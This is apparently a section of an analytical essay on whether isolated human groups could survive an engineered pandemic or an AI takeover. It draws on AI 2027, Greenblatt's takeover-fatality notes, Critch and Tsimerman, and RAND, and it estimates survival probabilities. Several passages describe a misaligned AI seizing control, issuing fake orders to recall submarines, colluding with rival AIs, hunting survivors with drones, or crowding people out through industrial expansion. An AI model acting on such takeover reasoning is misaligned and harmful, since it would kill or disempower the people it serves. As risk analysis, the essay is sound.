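One proposed method would detect the submarine's reactor. Nuclear reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater and steel so easily that a crew could not block them. Because they pass through detectors just as easily, a detector has to be enormous. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) calculates that a detector holding 20,000 tonnes of liquid in the Strait of Gibraltar would register an average of 1.6 signals from a passing submarine and 0.1 from other sources. If its operators raised the alarm at two signals, they would detect about half of the submarines that passed.

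The method works much less well in open water. Hallsjö estimates that similar performance would take 133 detectors across the gap of about 800 km between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Placing detectors six kilometres apart across the whole ocean would take about ten million, holding a total of 200 billion tonnes of liquid, more than 40 years of the world's oil production by weight. A pursuer could manage with fewer, since a moving submarine would pass many of them. But a captain could reduce the signal by more than 90% by slowing from 18 knots to five, on the paper's main assumption about reactor power.

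A submarine could probably stay hidden while it stayed submerged, even from an opponent with millions of robots, unless the AI invented much better sensors. But the crew has three to six months of food at most. In the story, both militaries have put AI at the centre of their operations, so Consensus-1 might know where the submarines patrol, or be able to call them home with an order that looked genuine.

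### A sealed bunker

A bunker stays in one place, and the contractors who built it, neighbours and earlier customers may know where it is. Heat from a generator or a fan could also reveal it. A government can keep its own bunkers secret from the public, but probably not from an AI that advises its leaders.

A cheap shelter inside a garage would be harder to spot. The world has more than a billion buildings, and most would be empty after the pandemic. If the same 320,000 search drones each checked ten buildings a day, checking every building would take at least ten months. A family with a year's food might therefore still be inside when a drone arrived. Thick doors can keep out looters, but a pursuer that knew about the shelter could wait for the food to run out.

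### A forest people

Tree cover hides people from satellites and high-flying aircraft, but fires and gardens show where they live. In 1978 Soviet geologists flying over a remote part of Siberia were looking for somewhere to land when they noticed a garden on a mountainside. It belonged to the Lykovs, a family who had lived there without outside contact for about forty years.

Outsiders already know roughly where many uncontacted peoples live, which is how Survival International can count them. A community that moved often and kept its fires small might avoid a few searches, but probably not repeated searches by drones that could fly beneath the trees. Its people would also not know that drones were dangerous.

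| Survivors | What hides them | What would reveal them | Danger they pose to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine crew | seawater | surfacing for food within months | nuclear missiles on some boats |
| People in a bunker | a billion other buildings | heat, radio signals, coming out to farm | engineers who might rebuild |
| Forest people | trees, no written records | fires and gardens | almost none |

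An AI would have the strongest reason to hunt the submarine crew, who would be the hardest to find. It would probably find the forest people more easily, but they would pose little threat to it.

### Time is on the pursuer's side

Survivors have to eat, and most will eventually need to come to the surface, plant crops or trade. A pursuer that can maintain itself can wait for this. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

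Even a small risk of discovery adds up over such periods. If the drones had a 2% chance of finding a community each year, the community would have a 36% chance of staying hidden for fifty years and a 13% chance for a century.

The risk of being found would probably rise as the community grew. A group of 50 that doubled every 23 years, as the people of Pitcairn did, would number about 1,000 after a century. Its wheat fields would have grown from about 15 hectares to 300, which people could spot from any aircraft. The group could stay small to avoid attention, but inbreeding or bad luck could then wipe it out.

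### Losing the land without being hunted

The drones may not be necessary, because the robot economy would eventually build over a hidden village's land. *AI 2027* gives the robot economy a doubling time of about a year. If its factories and solar panels covered 1% of the land and that area doubled every year, they would cover all of it in less than seven years.

Waste heat from an AI's industry could affect people even in places where it builds nothing. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an industry started at 20 terawatts, doubled every year and ran on nuclear fusion, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in just over nine years. That would warm the planet by 6–7 °C, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice. About three years later, the waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight,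 and the planet would be some 50 °C hotter than today. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the surface anyway. The AI might also stop expanding earlier or move its factories into space, since its machines would need cooling too.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower version in which nobody intends to kill everyone. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and people lose their economic and political power. Landowners find that solar panels earn more than crops, so food runs short. Machines kill violent protesters "as pests". Within a few years after commercial farming ends, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects, such as pollution.

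Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and in this story only "most" of the remaining people die. People who buy their food would starve first, while subsistence farmers and forest peoples could live on until machines took their land. Survival would depend on the industry stopping before it reached everyone.

RAND's team concluded that human extinction would be implausible unless someone deliberately sought it, according to a passage that The Sociable quotes. But the team did not study unlimited industrial growth, which could kill everyone as a side effect.

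### Why an AI might leave some people alive

If the AI already controlled the planet, a few thousand people with hand tools could hardly threaten it. Searching every forest and cave for them would use machines that it could put to other work. The last humans, like the last goats, would take the most effort to find, so the AI might decide not to hunt them.

*But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons for an AI to hunt down survivors. They might act against it ("Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"), and they might build another AI, which could become a serious rival. Both are good reasons to kill surviving engineers and soldiers early on. They are much weaker for the Sentinelese, who have no electricity, and weaker for everyone once the AI has destroyed the chip factories. But the search would take very little of the resources of an AI with 32 million robots, so even a small worry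 about survivors might be enough reason to do it.

The AI might also prefer to keep some people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt's main argument is that the AI would give up very little by sparing people. He thinks doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. It might care because of something it had learned in training, or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward it for keeping people alive. He thinks there is an 85%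 chance that the AI would have a small motive of this kind, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough.

It might fail, for example, if the AI was so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to it. If several AIs were racing to expand, each might fear falling behind if it held back. The AI might also never get round to doing something it cared about so little.

A commenter on the notes thinks there is at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. With Greenblatt's figures, the chance that the AI has a small motive and that this motive is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. Replacing the 0.85 with the commenter's highest figure, 0.15, lowers the result to 12%.

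The argument that an AI would give up a tiny share of its resources to satisfy a slight preference has another problem. A billionth of everything within its reach could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that always valued one more galaxy as much as the last would not give one up for a slight preference. The argument works best for an AI whose other desires become easier to satisfy as it gains resources.

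An AI that kept people alive might not leave the world fit for them. Greenblatt notes that it could destroy the environment and keep people in a shelter or, using even fewer resources, store copies of their brains. He counts copying people against their will as killing them, so by that standard the brain scans in *AI 2027* would not spare anyone. If the AI kept people in shelters, hiding could be a mistake, because the AI could only rescue people it knew about.

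Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to a hostile AI's industry, which he gives a 15% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, he gives only a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, a category that would include a pandemic followed by drones. By his estimates, the AI's construction is therefore a greater danger to people in hiding than a hunt would be.

Survivors might also hope to bargain with rival AIs. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* suggests that a misaligned AI might side with humanity against other AIs in return for most of the resources within reach. Another replies that people could not enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. The survivors in the story lack even this slim chance, because its AIs made a deal with each other.

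### Machines that still need people

Vermeer's article in Scientific American lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. The AI must have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing.

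The last requirement matters most for the hunt, because people run the power stations, replace broken chips and mine the fuel. If a pandemic killed enough of them, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down," according to RAND's report. If half of the 320,000 search drones then broke down each year and nobody replaced them, about 300 would be left after ten years and one after eighteen, so a community that could feed itself would only have to outlast them.

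An AI could avoid this by sparing the technicians it needed and some farmers to feed them, but humanity would not be extinct while the AI depended on these people. The Existential Risk Observatory, RAND's critic, suggests that an AI without robots could hire or persuade people to do its work. That could help an AI take power, but these workers would still be alive after killing everyone else.

*AI 2027* addresses this objection by placing the attack after the robot economy has mostly stopped needing to trade with people. In 2028 that economy still grows faster by trading with them, but by late 2029 only a few niche industries have anything to sell to it. Consensus-1 attacks several months later, when it can make and repair its own machines. If such an economy existed, RAND's objection would no longer apply.

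No such economy exists yet. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots are already in use and that a single software update could turn them over to an enemy. Its examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and household machines, which could do terrible damage in a city. But a hijacked delivery drone cannot build its own replacement or search the Southern Ocean. The paper also warns that if robots take over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack. That shift would also gradually end robots' dependence on people, which protects people now.

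### An unnamed better method

One critic of Buterin argued that a superintelligent AI would choose a better method than any person could describe. If so, the details of drones and detectors would hardly matter. Kokotajlo and his co-authors similarly compare writing their story to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

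The comparison supports the claim that the AI would win, since a beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how, but not the claim that this attack would kill everyone. If the AI would do something else, the pathogens and drones are only an illustration. In that case, showing that a submarine could escape them proves little about the real danger, and the story is not evidence that a pandemic could lead to extinction.

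A commenter on the critique of RAND complained that the critics had not named even one strategy that would work. Intelligence cannot remove every physical limit, but nobody knows which limits a superintelligent AI would face, and the ones that protect submarines today are partly limits of human engineering. Another commenter, in the same discussion as Buterin's response, suspected that arguments about methods were really about how much smarter than people such an AI would be.

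There is little reason to trust the fifth premise if an AI has total control, unlimited time and machines that can run without people. That judgement rests on the AI's power after the takeover, so it would be much the same if the AI had never released a pathogen.

### Human attackers

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts fear that people could use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The article adds that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control. For now, then, people would most likely be behind an engineered pandemic, perhaps with an AI's help.

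The survivor argument applies fully to human attackers, because any who wanted to live would be survivors themselves. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments makes a vaccine for its own staff, then releases lethal pathogens. Most of humanity dies, but if the vaccine works, thousands of the company's employees stay healthy.

Attackers who wanted everyone dead, including themselves, would first have to hunt down the other survivors. They would need ships, aircraft, fuel and crews at a time when the people who provide these were dying. A small group of extremists would have no navy. A large country's navy could reach most islands, but its sailors would have to keep killing strangers after their own families had died, and then kill each other.

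Robots could change this only if they kept working without people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, states hand their border defences to tens of millions of drones, which go on fighting as the humans around them die. But those drones have orders to attack rival countries, so they would not target an island that neither side had claimed. They would also break down eventually unless other machines repaired them. Hijacked robots would not threaten Tristan da Cunha either, even in the worst attacks that Vermeer and colleagues consider. By their rating, a hostile state could at most use the robots for general warfare, an organised group for several mass-casualty events and an individual for one.

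If a human attacker ever controlled factories that could build and repair search drones without human labour, the hunt for survivors could continue after the attacker's death. Survivors would then face much the same threat whether a person or an AI had ordered the hunt.

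## From many small chances to one probability

Most isolated groups would probably not survive. But humanity survives if even one group does, so the chance that at least one survives can be far higher than the chance that any particular group does.

### When each group has its own luck

Suppose there are n groups, each with a probability p of lasting, and one group's fate has no bearing on another's. The chance that all of them die out is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one lasts is

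1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 200 groups each had an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 87%. On average two groups would survive, but there would be about a 13% chance that none did.

The number of groups and each group's chance of surviving are both illustrative. A total of 200 is a reasonable order of magnitude because Survival International counts 196 uncontacted groups, and there are also islands, ships and shelters. Nobody has measured the chance that any of them would survive. With 200 groups, the probability that at least one survives drops to 18% if each has a 0.1% chance and rises above 99.99% if each has a 5% chance.

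It is also unclear what counts as one group, because communities that visit each other would probably catch the disease together. If the 200 groups were really 50 clusters, each with a single 1% chance of surviving, the chance that anyone survived would be only 39%.

### When one thing kills every group

A common cause is a factor that defeats many groups at once. If there is a probability c that something kills every group, whatever its own luck, the chance that at least one lasts becomes

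(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

| Chance of a common cause (c) | 200 groups at 0.1% each | 200 groups at 1% each | 200 groups at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 78% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 10% |

The chance that anyone survives is at most 1 − c, however many groups there are. If c is 0.9, raising each group's chance from 1% to 5% adds only about one percentage point to the overall chance of survival. So if two people agree that there are hundreds of groups, each with at least a few chances in a hundred, any disagreement about extinction must come from their estimates of c. Someone who puts each group's chance at one in a thousand could think extinction likely even if c is low.

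Contamination that persisted everywhere for generations would come closest to a true common cause, especially if it also killed crops, as mirror bacteria might. A pursuer could also reach everyone, but only if their machines could keep running without people.

Shared dependence on resupply is a weaker candidate because it kills only groups that need deliveries. If 150 of the 200 groups starved for this reason, the chance that at least one of the other 50 lasted would still be 39% if each had a 1% chance, or 92% if each had a 5% chance. Losing deliveries therefore reduces n but barely changes c. If the disease spreads only between people and nobody hunts the survivors, c is probably small.

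Uncertainty about the pathogen has the same effect as a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% probability that no isolated group could survive the disease, and a 50% probability that each group would have a 2% chance of surviving. Each group's chance is still 1% on average, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 87% to 49%. Using the 1% average in the simple formula therefore overestimates the chance that at least one group survives.

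### Surviving the outbreak and lasting for generations

The 1% chance has to cover every step from escaping infection to having descendants. One way to reach it is to assign a chance to each of the survivor argument's first four premises and let c cover the fifth, that nothing else kills the group. The chances in this table are invented.

| Premise | Chance for a group that has got this far | Groups left out of 200, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
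|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes infection | 20% | 40 | over 99.99% |
| Outlasts the danger | 50% | 20 | over 99.99% |
| Is large and mixed enough to reproduce | 20% | 4 | 98% |
| Can feed itself | 50% | 2 | 87% |

With these numbers, somebody would almost certainly be alive when the danger passed, and nearly all the uncertainty is about what would happen to them afterwards. The table slightly understates the chances of survival because it counts the 16 groups that are too small or unbalanced as lost, when some of them could join up.

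It could also overstate the survivors' long-term prospects. In one computer model of small populations, which included occasional years of very high mortality, even 5,000 people had only about a 50% chance of surviving. When the population grew by 2% a year, about 500 people were enough. Some populations in the model took centuries to die out, so a group could still be alive in 2100, about when most published forecasts stop, and yet be on its way to extinction.

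### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated global risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute organised. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about the near future. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives their median forecasts for engineered pathogens up to 2100, alongside those of the tournament's biorisk experts:

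| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain ("extinction") | 0.01% | 1% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | about 1 in 80 | about 1 in 3 |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about four for catastrophe and 100 for extinction. They disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophic pandemic would go on to kill nearly everyone.

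That fits the idea that the argument is about c, but doesn't prove it. The medians for the two outcomes may come from different people, and many pandemics that killed 10% of humanity would not come close to infecting everyone. If one catastrophe in ten was severe enough to leave only the 200 isolated groups, each with a 1% chance of surviving, the superforecasters' ratio of 1 in 80 would require no common cause. The experts' ratio of 1 in 3 would require a c of at least 0.23 even if every catastrophe was that severe, and about 0.62 if half were.

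If the Sentinelese, the people of Tristan da Cunha and a few forest peoples were the only humans left, humanity would have counted as extinct under the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. The tournament's figures are therefore somewhat too high for total extinction, although the 2100 deadline excludes cases in which survivors die out later.

The experts' 1% also comes from a very small sample. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts answered the final survey, and eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. They told a reader of Williams's post that they expected these experts to be more worried about extinction than, say, people at a global health security conference.

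Months of debate did not lead the superforecasters and the experts to agree on this question. Compared with their answers before the tournament, the superforecasters lowered their estimated probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

### Older estimates and what they counted

Williams compares the tournament's results with four earlier estimates. The best known, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), is a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the following century. The others come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey of participants at an Oxford conference, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report on global risks, and a 2021 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus. The table covers biological risks as a whole, so its XPT figures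 include natural pathogens.

| Estimate | Chance | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2.05% | human extinction by 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | extinction or a collapse without recovery by 2115 |
| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% | existential catastrophe by 2120 |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 0.17% | a fall in population of more than 95% by 2100 |
| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | 1.01% | fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
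| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% | fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |

Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If 82 million people survived a pandemic but their descendants never rebuilt an advanced society, that could count towards his figure without being extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* likewise groups extinction with damage so great that civilisation never recovers. If 70% of Ord's estimate covered outcomes that left people alive, his estimate for extinction alone would be about 1%, the same as the XPT experts'.

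But different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. A 95% fall in population would leave about 410 million people, which is far milder than extinction. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave it a lower chance than the XPT experts gave to fewer than 5,000 people being left.

All of these estimates are now dated. The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasters had not seen what later AI systems could do in biology.

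In a more recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) says that robust probabilities are not possible for this risk. He cites both Ord's 1 in 30 and a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who judged extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. He knows of no credible work describing a plausible route to extinction from a natural pandemic. He thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios combine one or more pathogens with other factors, which could provide the common cause that a disease alone would lack.

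### Did the forecasters consider isolated survivors?

The tournament's organisers did not ask for written explanations of the forecasts on extinction by pathogens, because they feared that discussion would produce dangerous information. The published results therefore do not show whether the seven experts considered submarine crews or uncontacted peoples, or what they expected would kill these groups.

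Some of the same forecasters did discuss isolated survivors when the tournament asked about extinction by AI. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted groups, so even 5,000 survivors would be very few. Another argued that humanity could survive the most extreme biological weapons if a single uncontacted tribe isolated itself completely. A third thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

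These arguments are about both p and c. The tribe that isolates itself is one group with its own good chance of surviving, while the raccoon comparison is a reason to think that nobody would hunt the remaining groups. None of the arguments deals with contamination that would reach a tribe without a visitor.

Outside the tournament, *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that biological risks could cause a major global catastrophe but questions whether they pose a significant risk of extinction.

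### How much the numbers can tell

Forecasters have nothing to check a probability of extinction against. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than a small town's and less than the world's. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the chance of extinction from bioterrorism has no such limits, so guesses can differ by many factors of ten. The wording of a question can change estimates just as much. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

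Forecasters' accuracy on other questions does not settle who is right about extinction either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-term predictions against what happened and found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The short-term results therefore give no reason to trust low estimates of extinction more than high ones. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter on existential hazards, cites Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment.

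Newer research covers smaller disasters, which are easier to reason about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

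These help show what the older figures imply, though they are not estimates of extinction. If the baseline of 0.3% held every year, Ord's estimate would mean that about one in nine such epidemics ended in existential catastrophe. For the XPT experts' 1%, about one in 23 would have to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and for the superforecasters' 0.01%, about one in 2,300. At 1.5% a year, each of these shares would be a fifth as large. The comparison is rough because it mixes different people, dates and definitions. Turning a forecast of attacks into one of extinction still requires estimates of p and c.

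### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that correcting three mistakes makes the value of reducing existential risk much lower than leading estimates suggest. He says that people often use the total risk over all future time when they should use the risk in a given period. He says they also ignore the other risks humanity would still face, and neglect how populations actually grow and shrink.

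A simple example shows why the other risks matter. If humanity had a 20% chance of extinction every century, it would survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of the risk in this century alone would raise that average to only five, because the 20% risk would return in the next century.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century. Removing this century's risk would raise humanity's expected future from 800 centuries to 1,000. People who think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period can therefore accept Thorstad's arithmetic and still give extinction enormous weight.

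Another reply relies on how many people might live in the future. Bostrom has suggested 10^52. Even if that had only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number would be 10^48, and making it 100 times smaller would still leave 10^46. But this reply depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge population, and Thorstad's point about population dynamics is a reason to doubt that the population would become so large.

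This affects how much a 0.01% chance that a pandemic would kill everyone should matter compared with the far likelier deaths of millions or billions of people, but it doesn't change that chance. Thorstad also doubts the probabilities. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* points to three posts in which Thorstad questions whether biological risk is as plausible as many effective altruists believe.
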